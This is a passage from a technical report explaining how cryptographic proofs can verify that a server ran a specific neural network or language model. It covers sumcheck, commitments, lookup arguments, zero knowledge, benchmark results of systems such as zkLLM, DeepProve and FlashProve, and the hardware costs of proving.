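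The most delicate requirement is that the prover can't predict the challenges. In the earlier sumcheck example, the correct polynomial was 5 + 7j + 2j² and the true sum was 19. A prover that claims 20 is very likely to fail if the challenge is random. But if it knows that the challenge will be 3, it can send 2 + 17j − j². The values at 0 and 1 are 2 and 18, which add up to 20, and the value at 3 is 44, the same as the correct polynomial's, so the false claim is certain to pass however large the field is.

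Zebra's drives make this requirement harder to meet, since thousands of verifiers receive the same challenges. If one prover could pass on to another which challenges it had received, the second could prepare false answers. Wahby and colleagues describe a way to do this even without a direct connection. A malicious prover could fail on purpose in a pattern that depends on its challenges. If the operator's response to the failures affected what other provers received, those provers could learn about the challenges from it. Zebra therefore requires operators to run independently of one another and to stop using any challenges that a verifier had seen before it rejected a proof.

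Storing the challenges also weakens the theoretical guarantee. The layered proof is sound against a prover with unlimited computing power, but Zebra generates its challenges from short random seeds and encrypts the drive. A prover that could break this cryptography could predict the challenges, so the whole system is sound only against provers that can't break it.

Finally, the operator has to decide what happens after a rejection. If the verifier has a kill switch, a Trojan can shut the system down by making the prover fail. Chips without a Trojan can also cause rejections, because a random fault in the proving circuits can spoil the proof of a correct answer. Operators who get used to occasional faults may then overlook a chip that is using faults to send signals.

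## From small networks to language models: lookup tables and commitments

Two restrictions rule out SafetyNets for a commercial language model. The client needed its own copy of the weights, and the provider had to train a special network that used squaring instead of ReLU. Later systems removed both restrictions. Polynomial commitments let a client check the weights' extension without having the weights, and lookup arguments prove almost any non-linear step by comparing it with a table. A hash function can also replace the client's random challenges, so the proof fits in one message.

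### Committing to the weights

A SafetyNets client uses its own copy of the weights to compute values of their extension, such as W(2, 4) = 9 for the small matrix W above. With a polynomial commitment, the server commits to the table of weights and can later prove the value of the table's extension at any point the client picks.

One way to build such a commitment starts with a Merkle tree. The server hashes each piece of the table using a cryptographic hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until a single hash, called the root, remains. Nobody can feasibly find a second table with the same root. The server can later reveal one piece of the table together with the few hashes that link it to the root. But W(2, 4) depends on every entry, so revealing a few entries isn't enough.

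An error-correcting code solves this problem. The Reed–Solomon code treats a row of numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial and lists the polynomial's values at more points than it has coefficients. The first row of W, (1, 2), becomes 1 + 2x, and the second, (3, 4), becomes 3 + 4x:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 7 | 11 | 15 |

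The server builds its Merkle tree from the columns of this longer table. To evaluate the extension at (2, 4), the server and verifier weight the rows of W by (1 − 2, 2) = (−1, 2) and the columns by (1 − 4, 4) = (−3, 4). The server combines the rows first and sends the result, −1·(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6). The verifier encodes (5, 6) the same way to get 5, 11, 17 and 23, then asks to see a randomly chosen column. If it is the last column, the verifier computes −1·7 + 2·15 = 23, which matches the last encoded number. The verifier then applies the column weights to (5, 6) itself and gets −3·5 + 4·6 = 9.

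To get a different answer, the server has to send a different pair, such as (5, 7), which would make the value 13. This pair encodes to 5, 12, 19 and 26, which agrees with the correct code only at x = 0, so a random column reveals the mismatch three times out of four. In practice the rows are much longer, and the verifier opens many columns. It also requests a random combination of the rows to check that the server encoded them properly.

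If the server opens 200 columns of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, the verifier receives about 800,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Newer schemes reduce this further by folding. The server combines two halves of the encoded table using a random weight, commits to the result, and repeats until only a few numbers remain. The verifier spot-checks each fold.

Some systems use elliptic curves instead of hashes. These systems can produce very short proofs, but they require large prime fields, their arithmetic is much slower, and a large quantum computer could break them.

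### Looking up a non-linear step

ReLU is a polynomial of very high degree over a finite field, but it is easy to write as a table. For the inputs from −2 to 1, the table has four rows: (−2, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the server commits to the input and output of every ReLU in a run, it only has to prove that each input-output pair is in the table.

LogUp, a method Ulrich Haböck published in 2022, does this for all the pairs at once. Suppose a run uses ReLU three times, with the pairs (1, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1).

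1. The server counts how often the run uses each row of the table, which gives 1, 0, 0 and 2. It commits to the pairs and the counts.
2. The verifier picks a random number β and turns every pair (a, b) into the single number a + βb. If β is 10, the table becomes −2, −1, 0 and 11, and the pairs from the run become 11, −2 and 11.
3. The verifier picks a second random number α, and the server proves the equation below, where the f's are the numbers from the run, the t's are the numbers from the table, and the m's are the counts.

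$$\sum_i\frac{1}{\alpha-f_i}=\sum_j\frac{m_j}{\alpha-t_j}$$

If α is 3, the left side is −1/8 + 1/5 − 1/8 = −1/20. The right side is 1/5 + 0/4 + 0/3 − 2/8, which is also −1/20. A finite field has its own version of these fractions. Modulo 101, for example, both sides equal 5.

Now suppose the server claims that the ReLU of −2 is 1. The false pair (−2, 1) becomes 8, so the left side contains the term 1/(α − 8). No row of the table produces this term, so the two sides are different functions of α, whatever counts the server committed to. Multiplying out the denominators shows that, with n lookups and a table of N rows, the two sides can still be equal at fewer than n + N values of α. The false pair can also go undetected if β gives it the same number as a real row, which in this example happens if β is 0, 1 or 2. Both accidents are very unlikely in a large field.

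The server has to commit to its counts before it learns α. If it knew that α would be 3, it could give the first row a count of −1 and make the false claim balance.

A language model needs billions of lookups, so the verifier can't add up the fractions itself. The server adds them in pairs, using

$$\frac{a}{b}+\frac{c}{d}=\frac{ad+bc}{bd}$$

and then adds the results in pairs until one fraction is left. These steps use only additions and multiplications, so the layered proof from the previous sections can cover them.

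The check misses a false pair that occurs exactly p times, because its fractions add up to p/(α − 8), which is zero in the field. A 61-bit prime makes this impossible in practice, but *Sable* uses a 31-bit prime and needs about 700 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens. It therefore splits the lookups into groups of fewer than p and checks each group with its own counts.

### Rounding, softmax and normalization

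Lookups also stop numbers from growing at every layer, a problem that prevented SafetyNets from proving deep networks. Suppose a layer produces 1,000 and the next layer needs that number divided by 256 and rounded down. The server commits to the quotient 3 and the remainder 232. The verifier checks that 3·256 + 232 = 1,000 and that the remainder is in a table of the numbers from 0 to 255. Without the table, the server could claim a quotient of 4 and a remainder of −24. The quotient needs a similar range check. Division by 256 always succeeds in the field, so every remainder has a matching quotient, usually a huge one.

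Most other non-linear steps need only small variations on this:

- GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU used in GPT-2, has a table of rounded outputs.
- To prove a maximum, as in max pooling, the server shows that no number in the group is larger than the claimed maximum and that at least one is equal to it.
- Softmax needs exponentials, and a table for every 16-bit exponent would have 65,536 rows. Since the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, the server can split the exponent into two 8-bit halves, look each one up in a table of 256 rows, and multiply. Dividing by the total then takes another quotient and remainder.
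- Normalization, which rescales the numbers inside a transformer to a standard size, needs a square root. The server can supply the whole-number part of the root and prove that it fits. For 30 it would supply 5, because 30 lies between 5² and 6².

These tools let a provider keep its trained weights and the usual architecture. However, the proof covers an integer version of the model, in which every step is defined on whole numbers. This version doesn't always choose the same word as the original.

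### One message instead of a conversation

The Fiat–Shamir transformation lets third parties check a proof and removes the wait for a client's challenge in every round. The server starts a transcript with the statement it wants to prove, which consists of the commitment to the weights, the prompt and the reply. It adds its commitments to the intermediate results and the lookup counts, then hashes the transcript to get β and α. It then adds each sumcheck polynomial in turn, hashing the transcript after each one to get the next challenge. Finally, it sends all its messages at once. The verifier recomputes every hash and makes the same checks as before.

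If a server alters a polynomial after seeing the challenge, the challenge changes too, so the server still can't tailor false claims to it. The transcript must also contain the statement being proved, including the reply. Otherwise, the server could compute the challenges first and then search for a false reply that fits them.

But the server can now make as many attempts as it likes in private. In a single sumcheck round with a polynomial of degree 2 and the prime 2⁶¹ − 1, a false claim has about a 2⁻⁶⁰ chance of surviving, which is negligible in a live exchange. A cheating server that tries a billion polynomials a second on each machine would need about 37 years with one machine, but little more than a day with 10,000. Non-interactive proofs therefore draw their challenges from much larger sets. *Sable* uses a set with about 2¹²⁴ elements, although the numbers in its computation have only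 31 bits. To slow down repeated attempts, it also makes the prover solve a puzzle that takes about a billion hashes before part of the challenge is revealed.

### What zero knowledge adds

The sumcheck polynomials reveal a little about the weights, as they did in SafetyNets, and so do the opened columns of a commitment. Each number they reveal is in effect an equation with the weights as unknowns, and someone who collects enough equations can solve for the weights. *Sable* does not provide zero knowledge, and it estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal a model's weights. That is harmless for an open model, but a busy commercial service could issue that many proofs very quickly.

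Random masks prevent the leak. In the earlier one-variable sumcheck, the polynomial 5 + 7j + 2j² adds up to 19. Before the check, the server commits to a random polynomial, say 4 + j + 3j², and announces that it adds up to 12. The verifier then picks a random multiplier, say 2, and the server proves that the first sum plus twice the second is 19 + 24 = 43. To do so, it sends the combined polynomial 13 + 9j + 8j², whose values at 0 and 1 are 13 and 30. A false first sum would still fail the check for almost every multiplier. Because the server chose the mask at random, the combined polynomial reveals nothing beyond the totals.

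The server protects the commitment in a similar way, by mixing random numbers into the table before encoding it. The columns it opens look random until the opened values outnumber those random numbers. After that, they begin to reveal the weights, so this kind of commitment can be used only a limited number of times.

Zero knowledge doesn't limit what a client can learn from the model's replies. It also doesn't necessarily hide the architecture, such as the number and size of the layers.

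### From image classifiers to whole replies

In 2021 Liu, Xie and Zhang presented zkCNN, which extended the sumcheck approach to ordinary convolutional networks, including ReLU and max pooling. It took 88 seconds to prove one run of a version of VGG16 with 15 million weights. Other researchers wrote compilers that turn a network into a circuit for a general-purpose proof system. These compilers handle many kinds of model but are slow on large ones. Song (2026), an independent researcher who built a separate system called *FlashProve-Next*, cites a time of 3,652 seconds for one such compiler, ZKML, on a GPT-2 model with 81 million weights, using 128 virtual processors.

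zkLLM, from 2024, was a much larger step. It combined the sumcheck protocol with a lookup argument that suits parallel hardware and a special protocol for attention. On one NVIDIA A100 GPU, it proved a pass of 2,048 tokens through Llama 2 with 13 billion weights in 803 seconds, or about 2.6 tokens a second. This is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that a proof could cover a model of a size that people actually use.

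In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues, who were concerned about model substitution, worked with a smaller model and made the proofs faster. According to *Sable*, zkGPT proves GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. That is far less than the hour ZKML took, but the processors and versions of the model probably differed, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

None of these times is for proving a complete reply. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as concentrating on components such as softmax, which may be a little unfair to zkLLM. A language model writes a reply by producing one token, adding it to the text, and running again. A proof that follows this procedure literally has to repeat the model for every token or keep track of a growing memory, and both make the proof much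 larger.

DeepProve avoids this by checking the finished text. In a transformer of this kind, the result at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point. So the prover can process the prompt and reply in a single pass, then show that each token of the reply is the one the model would have chosen after the tokens before it. DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer open model from Google. Splitting the work among several machines raises the rate to up to 1,855 tokens a minute. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds.

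Gailly and colleagues report a speedup of 20 to 60 times over earlier systems. The top of that range is roughly the ratio of zkGPT's 22 seconds for one token to DeepProve's third of a second. But DeepProve's figure spreads a fixed amount of work over the length of the reply and zkGPT's does not, so the ratio isn't a clean comparison of the two proof systems.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, an open-source system by researchers at Anthropic, EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400.7 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the largest model zkLLM proved.

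Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small routing network sends each token to only a few of the many sub-networks. Each token therefore uses only about 16 billion of the model's weights, and the prover's work depends on this smaller number. The weights also don't have to fit on the GPU. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the prover loads them from the computer's main memory one layer-sized segment at a time. One GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough if the computer also has about 290 GB of main memory.

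FlashProve uses the methods described above. It starts from a compressed version of the model with 4-bit weights, converts it into a function on integers, and replaces the non-linear steps with lookup tables. It works in a 64-bit field, commits to the weights with Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees, and uses zero-knowledge proofs to keep them hidden. Anthropic expects it to withstand attacks by quantum computers because it relies on hash functions rather than elliptic curves.

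The provider first commits to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes, and each client downloads 6.5 MB to receive the commitment. The server can answer requests as usual and produce the proofs afterwards, in batches. Each request is a window of up to 1,024 tokens. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, gives the speed on one H100 for three batch sizes:

| Windows per batch | Tokens per second |
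|---|---|
| 1 | 17.4 |
| 24 | 111.2 |
| 64 | 123.3 (unreliable on an 80 GB GPU) |

At these rates, one window alone takes about a minute to prove, while a batch of 24 takes less than four minutes, or about nine seconds per window. Most of the gain probably comes from loading and preparing the weights once for the whole batch. But a client may have to wait for other requests to fill the batch, and then for the batch to finish.

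A proof is about 18.8 MB, thousands of times the size of the text it covers. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop should be able to do it. The client doesn't need a GPU or the model's weights.

Pogorelec reports that proving takes the provider about 72 times as much GPU time as running the same model normally on eight H100s, and about 94 times as much when the ordinary server is under its heaviest tested load. According to Song, the 72-fold figure is relative to prefill, the stage in which a model reads a whole text at once. Generating text one token at a time usually takes more GPU time per token than prefill, so the ratio would be lower for a server that mostly generates text.

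### What a FlashProve proof covers

The figure of 111 tokens a second counts all the tokens the prover processes. By default, a proof treats the window as input and confirms only the most probable next token after it. A batch of 24 windows therefore confirms 24 tokens in nearly four minutes, or between six and seven a minute. This doesn't prove that the model wrote the reply, but it can still be useful for a spot check, because producing even one correct token requires running the committed model on the whole window.

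FlashProve also has an optional mode that checks every token of a stored reply. Its rule is looser than requiring each token to be the most probable one. That requirement would presumably reject many honest replies, because the integer version's first choice differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. At those rates, a 500-token reply would contain at least 30 disagreements.

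The available descriptions of FlashProve conflict on random sampling, which most chat services use. *Sable* states that FlashProve does not check the sampling, while Song lists decoding with a fixed random seed among the supported methods. *Sable* also points out that if a provider cuts a reply short, the remaining text still passes as a shorter reply. *Sable* proves the stopping rule and the sampling but does not hide the weights.

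The zero-knowledge commitment can be used for only 688,127 batches. At 24 windows per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests. A single H100 would take almost five years to reach that limit, but a provider running a thousand would need a new commitment in less than two days. Making one takes only 39 minutes, so the computation is manageable, but the provider would also have to convince its clients that each new commitment is to the same weights.

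### Checking the checker

Anthropic used its model Claude to help build FlashProve, whose protocol is complicated enough that a mistake could go unnoticed for years. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that because Claude's choices can be hard to audit, the team wrote the system's main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. The proofs cover completeness, soundness and zero knowledge.

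One verifier, written in C++, is fast and meant for everyday use. A second, written in Lean, is slow but comes with a proof that it accepts only the kinds of statement that the soundness theorem covers. The two agreed on every test proof. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the technical paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and confirm that they mean what the paper claims.

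The prover has no such formal check. This shouldn't affect soundness, because a correct verifier rejects false statements wherever they come from. It could affect zero knowledge, though, because the prover chooses the random numbers that hide the weights, and a bug there could leak a provider's weights through proofs that every client accepts. Song adds that the Lean proof of zero knowledge covers single requests but not yet batches, which are the source of the high speeds. A provider with very valuable weights might reasonably wait until the proof covers batches too.

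Anthropic calls the release "intermediate progress". The uses it has in mind include letting outside evaluators check that the model they tested is the one the public gets, and letting regulators confirm that a provider's chips are running approved models. The 1,024-token limit is a serious obstacle to both, because many real conversations and nearly all work by AI agents are longer.

### How far the proofs have come

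These are the published results for language models:

| System | Model | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| ZKML | GPT-2, 81 million weights | 3,652 seconds, 128 virtual processors |
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens, one A100 |
| zkGPT (2025) | GPT-2 | about 22 seconds, CPU |
| DeepProve (2026) | GPT-2 and Gemma 3 | 174 and 86 tokens a minute |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | 111 tokens a second, one H100 |

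The figures in this table are not directly comparable. The systems ran on different hardware, proved different models, and used different approximations of the original networks. Some checked a whole reply, while others checked a single step.

A rough comparison between zkLLM and FlashProve is still informative, because each ran on a single GPU. Per token and per weight used for that token, zkLLM takes about 54 times as long as FlashProve to produce a proof, partly because FlashProve ran on a newer GPU. Proving time per token has fallen a great deal in two years, but models have grown less than their total weight counts suggest. Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture of experts, has 30 times as many weights as the zkLLM model but uses only about a quarter more of them for each token.

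According to Constantin, the only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve, running in batches, would process 1,000 tokens in nine seconds. That is more than 5,000 times faster, though the two systems may have used different hardware and checked different things.

### Proofs of training

The same tools can prove a step of training. In each step, the trainer runs the network forward on some examples, works backwards to find how each weight affected the errors, and adjusts the weights. This consists mainly of matrix products, about three times as many as in the forward run alone. The proof has to connect a commitment to the old weights and the examples with a commitment to the new weights, and this is the difficult part, because the weights change at every step. If each new commitment took 39 minutes, as FlashProve's does, the commitments for a run of 100,000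 steps would take more than seven years. VeriLoRA (2025) makes the task smaller by proving LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains only a few small matrices added to them. It covers the forward run, the backward run and the update for models with up to 13 billion weights. Its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, since a training step is a different computation from a reply. Proving the full training of a large model is still far off. Developers spend enormous sums on such runs and would probably accept an overhead of a few percent, but today's proofs of much simpler computations multiply the work dozens of times over.

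## Where the cost of proving lies and what hardware can do about it

FlashProve needs about 72 times as much GPU time to prove a result as an ordinary server needs to compute it. Thaler's protocol adds only about n² steps to a matrix product that takes n³, but each added step takes far more computation than a step of ordinary inference, and a proof involves much more than matrix products.

### Why proving takes so much more work

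AI chips are fast partly because they multiply very short numbers, usually of 8 or 16 bits. Proofs need exact arithmetic in a finite field, whose elements have about 256 bits in systems based on elliptic curves and 31 to 64 bits in many newer ones. To multiply two 256-bit numbers with 8-bit multipliers, a chip has to multiply each of the 32 bytes of one number by each of the 32 bytes of the other. It then has to add up the 1,024 small products and find the remainder when the sum is divided by the field's prime. Two 31-bit numbers need only 16 small products.

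GPUs do most of their AI arithmetic in tensor cores, which multiply small matrices at low precision. Until very recently, provers left these cores idle and ran almost entirely on the GPU's slower integer units (Xia, Xu and Wang, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, 2026).

The prover also has to record every intermediate value of the computation. This record, called the witness, includes the results of each layer, the remainder from each rounding step and the input and output of each lookup. Xia and colleagues cite a figure of about 2.9 TB for the GPU memory that VeriLoRA, the system for proving fine-tuning, allocates in total during one step on a model with 7 billion weights. That is roughly 200 times the size of the weights in a 16-bit format. The step fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the prover works on one layer at a time.

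Committing to all this data is also slow. With a hash-based scheme, committing to a table of 268 million numbers (about 1.1 GB) and proving one value of the polynomial that encodes it took 463 seconds on a high-end server processor. If the data don't fit in the GPU's memory, the prover also has to move them to main memory or disk and load them again.

### Six provers and no single bottleneck

To find out which of these parts of proving takes the most time, Xia and colleagues timed six publicly available provers on two servers, one with 40 GB A100 GPUs and one with an 80 GB A100. They usually reported the median of three runs. The provers use different fields and security levels, so the shares of time are more informative than the absolute times. "Opening" here means proving the value of a committed table's extension at a random point.

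| Prover | Computation | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | one layer of Llama 2 (7 billion weights), 1,024 tokens | opening 35.9%, witness about 32% |
| zkLLM | the same layer, 2,048 tokens | witness 44.0%, opening 25.5% |
| VeriLoRA | fine-tuning step, 7 billion weights, 64 tokens | opening 46.7% |
| VeriLoRA | the same step, 2,048 tokens | opening 26.1%, witness 16.0% |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 (270 million weights), on a GPU | lookups and sumchecks that its timers can't separate, 45–63% |
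| Expander | one transformer block | sumchecks 80–85% |
| ZKTorch | a small feed-forward network | commitment 56.3% |

The sixth prover, VeriDP, which proves that training followed certain privacy rules, spent almost no time on commitments. A chip designer therefore couldn't make all proofs fast by speeding up a single operation.

When zkLLM's input doubled from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, the total time rose from 33.6 to 47.8 seconds. Opening took about 12 seconds in both cases, presumably because much of it concerns the weights, and a longer prompt doesn't add any. Computing the witness went from about 11 seconds to 21. The witness grows with the prompt, and its attention tables grow with the square of the prompt's length. These figures come from only one run at the shorter length and two at the longer, but VeriLoRA shows the same pattern more clearly. Between 64 and 2,048 tokens, its time to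 open the weights stayed at about 11.5 seconds, while opening the intermediate values went from 6.2 seconds to 54.6.

Moving data took at most 8% of the time wherever Xia and colleagues could measure it. Memory mattered more as a hard limit on what could be proved. A fine-tuning step on a model with 13 billion weights and 2,048 tokens needed 45 GB by the prover's internal measurement and 56 GB by an external one. Both figures exceed the capacity of a 40 GB card, but the step finished in 327 seconds on the 80 GB card. DeepProve failed on the smaller card even with a short prompt because the model's vocabulary table was too large. DeepProve also needed up to 260 GB of the server's main memory.

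Xia and colleagues then timed seven basic operations separately:

| Operation | Use | What limited it on an A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Field multiplication | almost every step | memory bandwidth |
| Sumcheck | matrix products and circuits | rate of integer instructions |
| Lookup | non-linear steps | threads waiting for each other, rate of instructions |
| Error-correcting encoding | hash-based commitments | memory bandwidth |
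| Hashing | Merkle trees | rate of instructions |
| Number-theoretic transform | converting polynomials between forms | irregular memory access |
| Multi-scalar multiplication | elliptic-curve commitments, as weighted sums of many curve points | arithmetic |

Some of these results contradict earlier work. Sumcheck used at most 59% of the available memory bandwidth in these tests, so faster memory alone would not have helped, although researchers usually describe sumcheck as limited by bandwidth. Xia and colleagues found the integer units mostly idle during the number-theoretic transform, whereas *ZKProphet* (2025), an earlier study of provers on GPUs, attributed the transform's slowness to those units. Another version of the transform, inside Xia and colleagues' encoder, came two to three times closer to the memory's full speed on the same card, apparently because it arranged its data better.

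### How much one faster operation can gain

Suppose an operation takes a fraction f of the proving time and new hardware makes it s times faster. The whole proof then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

For zkLLM at 1,024 tokens, opening takes up a fraction f of about 0.36 of the proving time. A chip that made opening instantaneous would therefore speed up the proof by 1/(1 − 0.36), or about 1.56 times. A chip that made opening ten times faster would already achieve 1.48 times. At 2,048 tokens, opening's share is smaller and the limit drops to 1.34 times. Eliminating the time spent on both opening and the witness would raise that limit to about 3.3 times.

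Farheen and Tsoutsos (2026) ran into this limit in *Chimera*. They moved the sumcheck of an existing prover, Spartan, to a GPU and made it eight times faster in one test, cutting its time from 673 to 84 milliseconds. Complete proofs of larger computations became only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster.

Software changes can also cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, and the time for one layer went from 29.1 seconds to 29.0. Keeping the prover running between stages, instead of restarting it, saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate values on the GPU instead of writing them to disk saved another 1.3. But a standard shortcut for multi-scalar multiplication added 1.3 seconds, because its fixed overhead exceeded the time it saved on small sums. A new way of computing the witness in integers added 2.2 seconds on this server but saved 4.8 on the other, perhaps because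 other jobs there were competing for the disk.

This was one sequence of changes to one program, so it doesn't set a limit on what software improvements can achieve. FlashProve's large lead over zkLLM suggests that redesigning the proof system gains far more than tuning an old one. The code that Xia and colleagues tuned also had a serious gap, since it still accepted proofs after they had altered the weights. Closing this gap might well make the code slower.

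### Hardware built for proofs

Nearly all provers for large language models run on GPUs, which AI companies already own. The main weakness of GPUs is limited memory. Other hardware can do better on particular operations, but the gains for a whole proof are usually much smaller. Xia and colleagues review an FPGA design by Hirner and colleagues that rearranges the error-correcting code to avoid random writes, because random memory accesses were slowing down the encoding step. The design made committing up to 264 times faster than in software, but a complete proof only 3.85 times faster.

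Custom chips have the largest published speedups. One design, zkSpeed, averages 801 times the speed of an ordinary processor. Most of these comparisons use different baselines, though. The designs also target particular proof systems, and within a few years researchers moved from 256-bit fields to small ones and from elliptic curves to hashes. A chip takes years to develop, so it could be out of date before it goes on sale.

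The choice of commitment scheme alone can change what a chip needs to do. A scheme based on elliptic curves needs fast multi-scalar multiplication, while one based on hashes needs fast encoding and hashing. Expander can use either. With hashes, its prover took 9.3 seconds instead of about 14 and its verifier took 2.4 seconds instead of about 6, but the proof was seven times larger. The two versions also used different fields, so the scheme may not explain the whole difference.

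Even for a single task, the best method can depend on the hardware. In *When Proofs Meet Hardware*, Mo, Guo and colleagues (2026) simulated two ways to prove that a polynomial is zero at every point of a given set, one using sumcheck and the other using the number-theoretic transform, with the same memory budget. Sumcheck was generally faster for high-degree polynomials. For low-degree ones, the number-theoretic transform was sometimes faster on medium-sized problems because it can reuse data already on the chip.

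Some designers therefore make their chips adjustable. In *ZKPU*, Ku, Zhou and colleagues (2026) build multipliers of different widths from 64-bit units. A single unit handles a 64-bit field, a 4-by-4 grid handles 256 bits and a 12-by-12 grid handles 768 bits. They report that complete applications run about 7.2 times faster than on earlier accelerators. A 31-bit field like *Sable*'s would presumably leave most of each unit unused, so this chip would also become less efficient as the trend toward smaller fields continues.

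Of the 20 proof accelerators that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three had been tested on machine learning, all on convolutional networks rather than language models. BatchZK, a GPU system, produced 9.52 proofs a second. LegoZK, a custom chip that exists only in simulation, ran circuits for three older image classifiers. The third, described in *ZK-Flex* (Putra, Duong and colleagues, 2026), was 5 to 11 times faster than earlier accelerators across its benchmarks.

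Nine of the 20 designs concentrate on multi-scalar multiplication or the number-theoretic transform, although provers for large models rely mainly on sumchecks and lookups. None is built around lookups or exploits the fact that a model's weights stay the same between requests. Only one speeds up witness generation, which took up to 44% of the time in zkLLM. *ZK-Tracer* (Cui, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip for a similar job, recording every step of a program so that its execution can be proved, but it is designed for general programs rather than neural networks.

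### Field arithmetic on matrix units

The alternative to a new chip is to run the proof on the matrix units that AI chips already have. *TensorZKP* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a GPU's tensor cores. It rewrites sumcheck and error-correcting encoding as matrix products, and the GPU's ordinary cores find the remainders modulo p while the tensor cores work on the next products. Proving a circuit with 2²⁵ (about 34 million) multiplications took 215 milliseconds, which was 955 times faster than on a CPU and 36.2 times faster than the best earlier GPU code.

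A language model would need a much larger circuit than that. One pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 7 billion weights requires around 10¹³ multiplications, and a circuit of that size would take about 18 hours to prove at TensorZKP's rate. Provers for neural networks avoid most of this work with Thaler's protocol for matrix products, but TensorZKP's speed on that kind of proof is still unknown.

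Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) have even larger matrix units, which multiply 8-bit numbers, but ordinary proof code doesn't use them well. *Leveraging ASIC AI Chips for Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) found that GPU programs for computing on encrypted data, which uses related arithmetic, run on a TPU's slower vector unit and leave the matrix unit idle. Carrying digits in long multiplication also forces a TPU to shuffle data constantly.

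*Enabling AI ASICs for Zero Knowledge Proof* (Tong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids carries by storing each large number as its remainders modulo several small numbers. With the moduli 7, 11 and 13, for example, 20 becomes (6, 9, 7) and 25 becomes (4, 3, 12). To multiply them, the chip multiplies each pair of remainders separately, reduces each product by its modulus, and gets (3, 5, 6), which represents 500. This works for any result below 7 · 11 · 13 = 1,001.

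The proof needs the result modulo its own prime, say 29, and that step is harder. The chip can rebuild 500 from its remainders with three fixed constants, 715, 364 and 924:

$$3\cdot715+5\cdot364+6\cdot924-9\cdot1001=500$$

Since only the remainder modulo 29 matters, the chip can replace every constant with its own remainder modulo 29:

$$3\cdot19+5\cdot16+6\cdot25-9\cdot15=152$$

Both 500 and 152 leave a remainder of 7 when divided by 29, so 152 is a correct answer that the chip hasn't fully reduced. The chip uses the remainders to estimate how many times to subtract 1,001, which is 9 here. A real system uses larger moduli to leave room for unreduced numbers. Because the constants never change, doing this step for many numbers at once is mostly multiplication by a fixed matrix, which TPUs do well.

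This made the arithmetic up to 90 times faster than a standard method on the same TPU, but it doubled the memory each number takes. With eight TPU chips, the system did number-theoretic transforms in a 753-bit field up to ten times as fast as an earlier GPU prover. It was about level with the GPU on multi-scalar multiplication at that width and slower at 256 bits. The GPU was an NVIDIA V100 from 2017, so these results don't show that TPUs beat current GPUs. The advantage also shrinks as numbers get shorter, and the newest provers for language models use much shorter ones.

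### An accelerator that proves its own work

A chip that both runs a network and proves the result would ideally do the network's arithmetic only once. Most provers now repeat it, because the model runs in floating point and the proof needs integers. If the model itself ran on 8-bit integers, its sums of products would fit into the proof's field, and the chip could use them in the proof directly. Generating the witness would then take almost no extra computation. According to Xia and colleagues, the company Attestable has built a prover around 8-bit integer matrix products and reports on its blog a speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion weights, on one H100.

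The proof still needs wider arithmetic, because the verifier's random challenges can be any elements of the field. SafeTPU reused its accelerator's multipliers, which were already wide enough. An 8-bit chip would have to combine narrow multipliers. Three recent designs for encrypted computing suggest that this needn't take much extra hardware, though none is a complete prover. *Low-Cost Multi-Precision Systolic Arrays for Accelerating FHE NTTs on AI ASICs* (2026) adds circuits to the last row of a matrix unit to reassemble large numbers from their pieces. For a 4,096-point transform, this cut the work outside the unit from 2,176 clock cycles to 256, while the unit itself still took 3,566. *MPX* (Alexakis, Schoinianakis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2026) describes a matrix unit that can also multiply polynomials, with 20% more area. *FHECore* (2026) proposes a GPU unit that computes remainders in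 hardware, and its design would also suit zero-knowledge proofs.

Hashing consists largely of steps other than matrix products, so the chip would need separate circuits for it, and probably for lookups. It would also need somewhere to store the witness. Xia and colleagues suggest that network cards could commit to intermediate values instead of the GPU, as they travel between chips, but know of no published design that does this. The proving circuits should be programmable in case the proof system changes again.

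Even then, a provider would have to decide how much of the chip to use for proofs. If it split the hardware equally between proving and inference, the proving half would have to be about 72 times as efficient at proving as a GPU running FlashProve is today to prove every result as fast as the network produced it. Without that improvement, it could prove only about one result in 72.

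## Which function was proved: integers, floating point and reproducibility

The equation y = F(W, x) requires F to give one output for each set of weights W and input x. An ordinary GPU server often doesn't meet this requirement, because it can give different replies to the same prompt a minute apart with the same weights, even when it runs the requested model and always picks the most probable token. Someone therefore has to define F exactly before a chip can prove that it computed F.

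### Why the order of addition changes the result

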